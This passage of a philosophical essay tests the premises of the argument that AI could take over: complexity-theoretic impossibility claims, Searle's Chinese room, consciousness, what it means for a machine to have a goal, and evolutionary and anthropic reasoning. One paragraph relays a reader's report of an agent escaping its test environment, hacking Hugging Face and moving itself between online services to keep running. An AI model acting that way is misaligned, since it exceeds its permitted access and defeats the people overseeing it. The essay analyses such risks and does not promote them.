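They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

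Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks at random. δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The requirement is very weak. If a quarter of the possible behaviours would pass as human and ε is 1/n², then at n = 100 the program has to succeed 25.01 per cent of the time, and the engineer's method needs only a modest chance of producing such a program.

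According to the "Ingenia Theorem", AI-by-Learning is intractable even so. The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples that each pair a string of n bits with a single further bit. The solver is promised that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

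Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by feeding its samples to the method as if they were human situations and behaviours. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, enough attempts will almost certainly produce one that beats chance. If none exists, no program the method finds will beat chance. Either way, this quickly gives the right answer with high probability. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

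Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that its likeness to people will disappear under careful testing.

### Whether the theorem is about people

The proof's weak point is its claim to be about human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) mainly objects that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. In the description of the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that works on human behaviour need not work on those, but the appendix to the original paper requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof therefore rules out a method that can learn everything,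 and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are too hard to learn.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although computers learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

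Real data have structure that a learning method can exploit. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. MIT's Poggio Lab says the world is learnable in principle because of a related principle, "sparse compositionality", which means roughly that complicated patterns are built from simple parts that each depend on only a few things. The theorem doesn't settle whether human behaviour has enough of this kind of structure to be learnable, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite claim.

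Some complicated procedures that people can carry out with pencil and paper, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, produce results that no learner could predict. This doesn't repair the proof, because other people can't predict those results either, so failing to predict them doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. AI-by-Learning requires behaviour that a human might show, and a program that played chess far better than any human would often fail that test. A system that seized power by methods no person would have thought of would fail it too. So even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate people wouldn't show that they can't match people's results.

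Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level AI. They cite the 2024 theorem as support but don't address Guerzhoy's objection in the main text.

### What the theorem assumes about hard problems

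The theorem also assumes that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and if the two classes are the same, NP-hardness is no barrier to a fast solution. Because the learner in the proof relies on random samples, the theorem needs a slightly stronger version of the assumption, that methods using random numbers can't solve every NP problem quickly either. Guerzhoy says that arguments of this kind rely on both assumptions.

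Neither assumption specifies how hard the hard problems are. For that, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps. The exponent still grows, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

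The result doesn't affect the Ingenia Theorem, since P and NP may still differ, but it weakens what people can say about the cost. Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to situations of human complexity would "necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources". The assumption behind their theorem supports only the claim that the cost eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. A cost of n^(log log n) also does that, but at n = 1,000 it is about nine billion steps, which takes a computer a few seconds. By contrast, 2^1000 has 302 digits. The stronger claim has lost its most natural support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

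This doesn't show that hard problems are now easy. Fortnow points out that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, and that the method brings no improvement for other famous NP problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. The method also has no practical value. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates that the best version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

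The episode is also a reason for caution about the kind of evidence that supports such assumptions. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published reasons he had written two years earlier for thinking that P and NP differ in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed. He was more persuaded by another, that a fast method for one of the hardest NP problems would give a fast method for all of them. He says that neither is a proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also survived 27 years of attempts to refute it.

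Guerzhoy thinks physicalists in particular should be wary of this argument. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution didn't solve their problem, because it never had to learn from recordings of human behaviour. But they would then be conceding that a physical process can arrive at human intelligence by another route, and engineers might find one too.

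### What AI systems can do in late 2026

People can now judge step 2 partly by what machines do, not only by theories of the mind. Mathematics is a good test because Lucas and Penrose thought human mathematical insight exceeded what any computer could do.

In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recounts a conversation with Fortnow on 1 September, just after OpenAI had solved ten open problems. Gasarch said he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and they agreed that this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In May, Gasarch had suggested that such results might be rare and might depend on the necessary mathematics already existing. He now says that this prediction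 "did not age well" and that nearly all theorems use mathematics that somebody already knew.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote the next day in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI solved fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that none of the results helps settle whether P equals NP. Later that month an internal Claude model at Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A proof-checking program has verified the result, so its correctness doesn't depend on how much of it people or the model understood.

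These results count against the idea that trained systems can only repeat what is in their data, since nobody had solved the problems before. They also fit badly with van Rooij and colleagues' 2024 forecast that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". Van Rooij and colleagues could still say that the systems don't think as people do. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, and it wouldn't affect whether a plan works.

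Mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a machine could run a company or persuade a general to change sides. But a sceptic who denies step 2 can no longer rely on the general claim that machines can't reason. The sceptic has to name an ability that people have, that no machine could match, and that a machine would need in order to take control.

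## Consciousness, understanding and goals: what takeover requires of a machine

Whether machines could take control depends on what they do. Doubters often say that machines lack understanding, consciousness or desires. They may be right about all three, but it doesn't follow that people are safe.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with some Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. People outside send in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols sent in are questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.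 He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Searle was replying to claims about programs like those of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple restaurant stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though that detail isn't in the story. Some researchers thought the programs literally understood the stories, a view Searle calls "strong AI". He has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

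According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes another reply, that the running program might create a mind distinct from Searle's. If someone asked in Chinese what the person in the room had eaten for breakfast, the answer wouldn't be about Searle's breakfast. His ignorance of Chinese may therefore be poor evidence about whoever, if anyone, is answering. Philosophers still disagree about this.

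Searle says that a machine could obviously think, because people are machines that think. He thinks an artificial brain with neurons enough like ours could too, and perhaps so could something with a quite different chemistry. He denies only that running a program is sufficient for thinking. So he accepts step 1, that a physical system produces human intelligence, but rejects computationalism about understanding.

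Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't affect steps 2 to 4, which concern how well machines can perform. He stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so the room can't show that machines will answer badly. If people outside asked how to break into a bank's computers and followed the answer, the bank would lose its money whether or not anything in the room understood the question. If the room answered better than any human expert on nearly every subject, it would be superintelligent in Chalmers's behavioural sense, with no more understanding than before. The argument doesn't support these steps either, because Searle only supposes that someone has written the rule book.

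### Searle on machines without desires

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued against the idea of AI takeover, writing that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, 2015). Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes his reasoning. Searle grants that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But he thinks that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

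Hibbard replies that Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A system that plans and acts exactly as if it had a goal has the same effects as one that really has it. MIRI illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denies that Deep Blue literally played chess, since it wasn't conscious of playing. But a man trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush him, would need to know which positions the computer's moves tend to bring about, and how reliably. Whether it literally plays chess would make no difference to his safety.

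Bostrom had anticipated the objection in the book Searle was reviewing. He made no assumption about whether a superintelligence would be conscious, or whether its states would have "true intentionality", that is, really be about anything. MIRI notes that Searle doesn't mention these passages.

Searle could argue better that if machines have no desires, perhaps any harm they do must come from somebody else's desires. He easily imagines a person programming robots to kill, which would be misuse, not takeover. But programs also do things that nobody wanted. MIRI gives the example of the firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software. MIRI also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warns of a similar problem in more capable systems. If a system maximises a quantity that depends on only some of the things people care about,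 it will often push the others to extremes. A trading error is a long way from takeover, but it shows that software can do great damage without anyone or anything desiring it.

Searle's support for the claim that no computer could have desires is also thin. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a forum thread about the review, points out that Searle argues by comparing human thought with a spell-checking program on a laptop. Most people would agree that a spell-checker has no desires, but this is weak evidence that no program could have them.

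### Biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism about consciousness, which resembles Searle's view of understanding. Seth defines this as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He uses "consciousness" to mean experience of any kind, which he thinks bats probably have and stones probably don't. He doesn't appeal to a soul or vital force, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. He is a physicalist who doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness.

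Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) gives several reasons for this doubt. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but brains have no such division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a chip that perfectly replaced one would need a metabolism too. Seth also points out that an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, whereas a living brain must constantly keep itself from decaying.

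These are good reasons to think that brains differ from computers, but weaker reasons to think that consciousness depends on the differences. A reader of *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026), Nathan Gardels's article about Seth's essay, complained that the argument was missing this step. Seth offers reasons to doubt that anyone could build a conscious artefact, but doesn't claim to prove that it's impossible.

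Seth's view is no reason to dismiss takeover. He says that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness mostly about being, and he expects AI systems to get smarter. A physicalist can therefore believe that no digital computer will ever feel anything and still accept steps 2 to 4. He also warns in his essay that if people believe AI systems have feelings and grant them rights, they may be unable to turn the systems off, "even if they act against our interests".

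### How consciousness could affect the risk

Rufin VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that whether AI is conscious and whether it threatens humanity's existence are separate questions. He is concerned with the risk that AI would eradicate humanity, but his reasoning applies equally to takeover that leaves people alive. He treats intelligence and consciousness as independent scales, and says that the risk rises with intelligence and, to a first approximation, doesn't depend on consciousness. He imagines making today's AI systems conscious without making them more intelligent, and compares the result to a conscious cockroach, mouse or parrot, which would hardly threaten humanity's survival.

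The comparison seems out of date now that AI systems solve famous problems in mathematics, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a very capable system became conscious but its abilities and goals stayed the same, it would be as dangerous as before.

VanRullen takes that exception seriously, since a conscious machine might feel empathy for people and so be less inclined to harm them. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who says that without the capacity for empathy "our computers are sociopaths". At least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk. VanRullen says only that this outcome is conceivable, and he acknowledges that humans are conscious and have been the main source of existential threats so far. A conscious AI might also turn against people who mistreated it. This bears on step 6, whether the goals of AI systems will conflict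 with what people want.

Consciousness might also be necessary for some abilities, a hypothesis VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy". His candidates for such abilities include general reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking. If he is right, AI companies might be unable to build human-level AI without making it conscious, deliberately or by accident, in which case the most dangerous systems would all be conscious.

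Someone could combine this hypothesis with Seth's view to make a real objection to step 2. If some necessary kind of reasoning requires consciousness, and digital computers can't be conscious, then digital computers can't match people. But recent AI makes it hard to hold both claims. Digital computers have proved theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. So either that kind of reasoning doesn't require consciousness, or some digital computers are already conscious. The objection might still hold for some other ability.

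### What it takes to have a goal

Step 5 is the claim that some machines will pursue goals through long plans. If a goal doesn't have to be a conscious desire, something else must distinguish a system that has goals from a rock rolling downhill.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer relies on the intentional stance, his term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* contrasts it with two other stances. People take the physical stance when they predict the weather from the laws of physics, and the design stance when they expect a computer to do the job its makers intended. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett counts something as an intentional system if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour successfully and more efficiently than the alternatives. A good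 chess program qualifies because its opponent can't follow millions of calculations but can expect it to take an unguarded queen.

Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that people can detect them only by taking the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies his view to AI safety and recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it really is one.

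Decision theorists have a more exact model. They describe an agent by its credences, which are its degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and its utilities, which measure how desirable it finds each outcome. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ),

where the sum covers every possible state of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and sₐ is the outcome of doing a in that state. To see how the weighting works, take a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. An agent in this model always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

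Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a popular argument that advanced AI would behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Mathematicians have proved that an agent behaves this way if its preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences. A trader with circular preferences might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple, ending up back with an apple but three pence poorer. According to the argument, a highly capable AI wouldn't leave itself open to exploitation, so it would satisfy all four conditions.

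Bales rejects the argument at every stage. One of the four conditions, continuity, means roughly that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a better one. Nobody has shown that violating it leads to a guaranteed loss. The drawbacks of avoiding exploitation may also outweigh the benefits. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet successful companies use majority votes. Swindlers also usually lie to their victims instead of looking for circular preferences like these.

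His last objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, is the most damaging. The fruit trader may value a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. The example comes from a debate with Rohin Shah, who wrote *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). So someone who knows only that a future AI will maximise expected utility knows nothing about what it will do.

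The model is useful only to someone who also knows something about the utilities. Bales gives the example of a utility function that adds one unit for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, without limit. A system with that function would never be finished. But only evidence about the system could show that it had such a function, and the theorem can't supply that evidence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defends a weaker claim, that a system that already had some goals would be under some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't specify how strong the pressure would be.

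### Boudry's two kinds of goal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" misleads people because it has two meanings. He says evolved creatures have lasting drives that don't depend on context and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He thinks people who fear AI domination project the first kind of goal onto machines that have only the second.

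Unlike Searle, Boudry doesn't think that real interests require consciousness. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but the markings help its genes to spread. He argues that a language model gains nothing comparable by misleading someone, so it only appears to deceive. He admits that this appearance "can be worrying enough". Someone who acts on a false answer is just as badly off whether or not the machine had anything to gain.

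Boudry is right that people shouldn't assume a machine has an animal's drives, but step 5 doesn't make that assumption. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan's view that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". But people build such systems in order to give them input, and that input can be an instruction to run a company for a year.

His objection about unity is stronger. He cites Eric Drexler's observation that many AI products combine dozens of models, which start up for brief tasks and leave no lasting entity behind. It is unclear what would hold a long-term goal in such a product. Still, a company can pursue a plan for decades while its employees come and go, because the plan is in its records and instructions. Engineers could give a collection of models a lasting plan in the same way, though whether they will is an empirical question.

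### A thermostat, a chess program and a software agent

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, defines goal-directedness by "internal coherence" and "behavioral flexibility". Flexibility is easy to test by blocking the usual way of getting a result and watching whether the system finds another. The last row of the table applies this test to three machines, and the other rows apply the definitions above.

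| Meaning of "has a goal" | Thermostat | Chess program | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a conscious desire | No | Almost certainly not | Disputed |
| Is easiest to predict as a rational agent | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Maximises some utility function | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |
| Has lasting drives and a sense of self | No | No | Not shown |
| Finds new ways to reach a result | No | Yes, on the board | Yes, across many computer tasks |

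A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold. Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to thermostats, and the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that they can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs just as people do is false. Whoever is right, the intentional stance adds very little here, because anyone who knows the thermostat's one rule can already predict what it will do. If somebody disconnects the boiler, the thermostat keeps signalling to it and never tries another way to warm the room.

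If its opponent blocks one attack, a chess program searches for another, and it may plan many moves ahead. But it can only choose legal moves, so it can't distract its opponent or stop anyone from switching it off. MIRI describes the machine Bostrom has in mind as something like Deep Blue, but expert at arranging the physical world instead of a chessboard.

A software agent of 2026 is somewhere in between. It is typically a language model that can operate a computer without a person approving each step. Suppose an engineer asks one to speed up a slow website and then goes home. Over several hours the agent reads the code, tries a change, drops it when the pages load no faster, and tries something else. If a file is missing, it looks for a copy. The engineer could predict much of this by assuming that the agent wants a faster website, but would have no hope of predicting it from the billions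 of numbers inside the model. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* similarly argues for judging language models by their behaviour, and on that basis classes them as agent-like programs rather than tools.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay describes a more alarming case, in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader says the agent moved its operations between public online services over a weekend without human help, and calls this "functional self-preservation". The behaviour was flexible and lasted for days, which counts against Boudry's description of machine goals as narrow and short-sighted. It doesn't show that the agent had a drive to survive, because an agent may also keep itself running just to finish a task.

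Whether step 5 is true depends on which sense of "goal" in the table one uses. If maximising some utility function is enough, step 5 is trivially true, but a twitching creature also has goals in that sense, so having them is not in itself a reason for fear. If a goal has to be a conscious desire or an evolved drive, step 5 may well be false, but the argument for takeover doesn't depend on goals of that kind. It depends on machines that keep finding ways to bring about a distant result when something gets in their way. Software agents already do this for hours at a time. Whether any will do it for years, and outside the tasks people set them, is an empirical question that neither physicalism nor computationalism settles.

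## Evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built

Evolution is the remaining part of the scientific picture that is supposed to make people worry about takeover, and it bears mainly on step 3, the claim that people can and will build machines that match human intelligence. Natural selection produced the human brain without planning, which may suggest that engineers, who do plan, should be able to produce something as good. This inference depends on two empirical assumptions: that human intelligence wasn't a fluke, and that engineers can do what evolution did.

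### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers states the argument in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Hardly any biologist would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Chalmers supports it by saying that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, and that people, who have both, should be able to work much faster. He admits that someone could reject it by holding that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to reproduce, or enormous luck. He therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second more plausible. But this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will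 now deny the first premise instead.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
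4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with a claim about computers. An evolutionary algorithm generates many variants of a program, tests them, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats the process. According to this version, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant natural selection on a human timescale, and so will produce similar results.

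The claim that engineers can do what evolution did is a generalisation with a mixed record. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people have managed but that are hard for evolution. But evolution also produced the mosquito, which weighs a few milligrams, finds its own fuel and copies itself, and no engineer has built a machine that does all that. A person can therefore consistently accept everything biologists say about human origins and still doubt that engineers can build intelligence.

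Shulman and Bostrom say that support for this premise has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, for instance from the record of AI research. That record was discouraging in 2010, when Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that someone who expects AI researchers to find enough clever tricks doesn't need evolution as evidence, because they will expect the researchers to succeed even if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve.

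### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

The other assumption is that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom show that this doesn't follow from the fact that it did evolve. They describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where there are observers.

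Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would expect to find themselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that evolving it isn't that hard. The presence of intelligence doesn't provide the same kind of evidence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet where intelligence had never evolved.

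Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should think of themselves as random members of a group of observers called the reference class, such as all members of civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Suppose a thousand planets have life, and two theories seem equally probable. On the easy theory, all thousand planets produce a civilisation of the same size, while on the hard theory only ten do. Someone who accepts SSA keeps their probability for the easy theory at 50 per cent, because every member of a civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever theory is true. Someone who accepts SIA raises it to about 99 per cent, because there are a hundred times as many observers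 if the easy theory is true.

On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000. Even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false. This part of the evolutionary argument is therefore almost beyond doubt for anyone who accepts SIA.

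Shulman gives an example that makes SIA seem reasonable. A radio station tosses a coin, then calls one number from the phone directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is much more likely than heads. SIA treats existing as something like getting the call. An obvious objection is that people who don't get a call can notice that they didn't, unlike people who never exist.

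*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) disputes the idea that our existence is neutral evidence about how easily life begins. It argues that, by the same reasoning, your existence would tell you nothing about whether your parents were using contraception when they conceived you, since you exist either way. That conclusion does sound wrong, but SSA can explain why. Most people's parents weren't using contraception when they conceived them, so a random person's parents probably weren't either. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer SIA.

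SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe a similar problem with a related rule by the statistician Radford Neal in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. In their example, Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell. If she starts with a suitably open mind about how often life arises, she can conclude from her existence alone that life almost certainly arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

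SSA also has an awkward consequence. Roughly 50 billion people have lived so far, and someone who reasons as if they were randomly sampled from all humans, past and future, should lower their probability that vastly more will follow. Philosophers call this the Doomsday argument.

Brewer and colleagues propose an alternative that is close to SSA. Alice takes into account both that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is that person, out of everyone she might have been. If observers arise on each of N suitable planets with probability p, the weight of her evidence for a given value of p is proportional to

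1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is the probability that at least one planet has observers. With a million planets, this is almost exactly 1 if p is one in ten and still about 0.63 if p is one in a million, so her existence barely distinguishes between them. If p is one in a billion, it falls to about 0.001. Her existence counts strongly only against theories on which there would probably be nobody at all.

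The size of the universe therefore matters. Astronomers can see about 10^22 to 10^24 stars. If there were no others, odds of one in 10^1000 would make it almost impossible for anyone to exist, so we could reject odds that low. But the universe may be far larger than the part we can see, or infinite, so we can't rule them out this way. Even odds of one in 10^22 would give engineers almost no chance of succeeding by repeating what happened here.

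### Crows and octopuses

People who reject SIA can still learn from the details of evolution. The selection effect guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice or in animals outside our line of descent. So if an ability evolved independently more than once, that is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

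The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to that level of intelligence.

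The luck may have come earlier, though. All these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. That ancestor could also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes of very different designs evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had.

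Or the luck may have come later, between crow-level and human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence, just as a few improvements don't turn a chess program into a scientist. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence that reaching it is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate this.

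### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had taken a large share of the available time to appear. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we live on one of the few planets where it evolved in time.

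Carter suggested that evolution required a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete them all within a habitable period of length T, the share that do so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. With one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would have finished that early. With seven steps the share would be about 21 per cent, and with twenty about 1 per cent. The number of hard steps is therefore probably small. Carter at first proposed one or two, when he thought the Earth had much longer left, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) sets out a version with six, from the origin of life to animals with very large brains.

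A small number of steps doesn't mean each was easy. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and supposed that we hear only from those who succeed. One lock might take a hundred hours on average and another a million years. In the successful attempts, both take about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. A single hard step could therefore have had odds of one in 10^1000, and we couldn't tell from how long it took.

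But the model does help to show when the difficult steps in the evolution of intelligence occurred. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Any others probably came much earlier, and some of those may not matter to AI, because engineers already have computers and don't have to invent the cell.

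Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from following.

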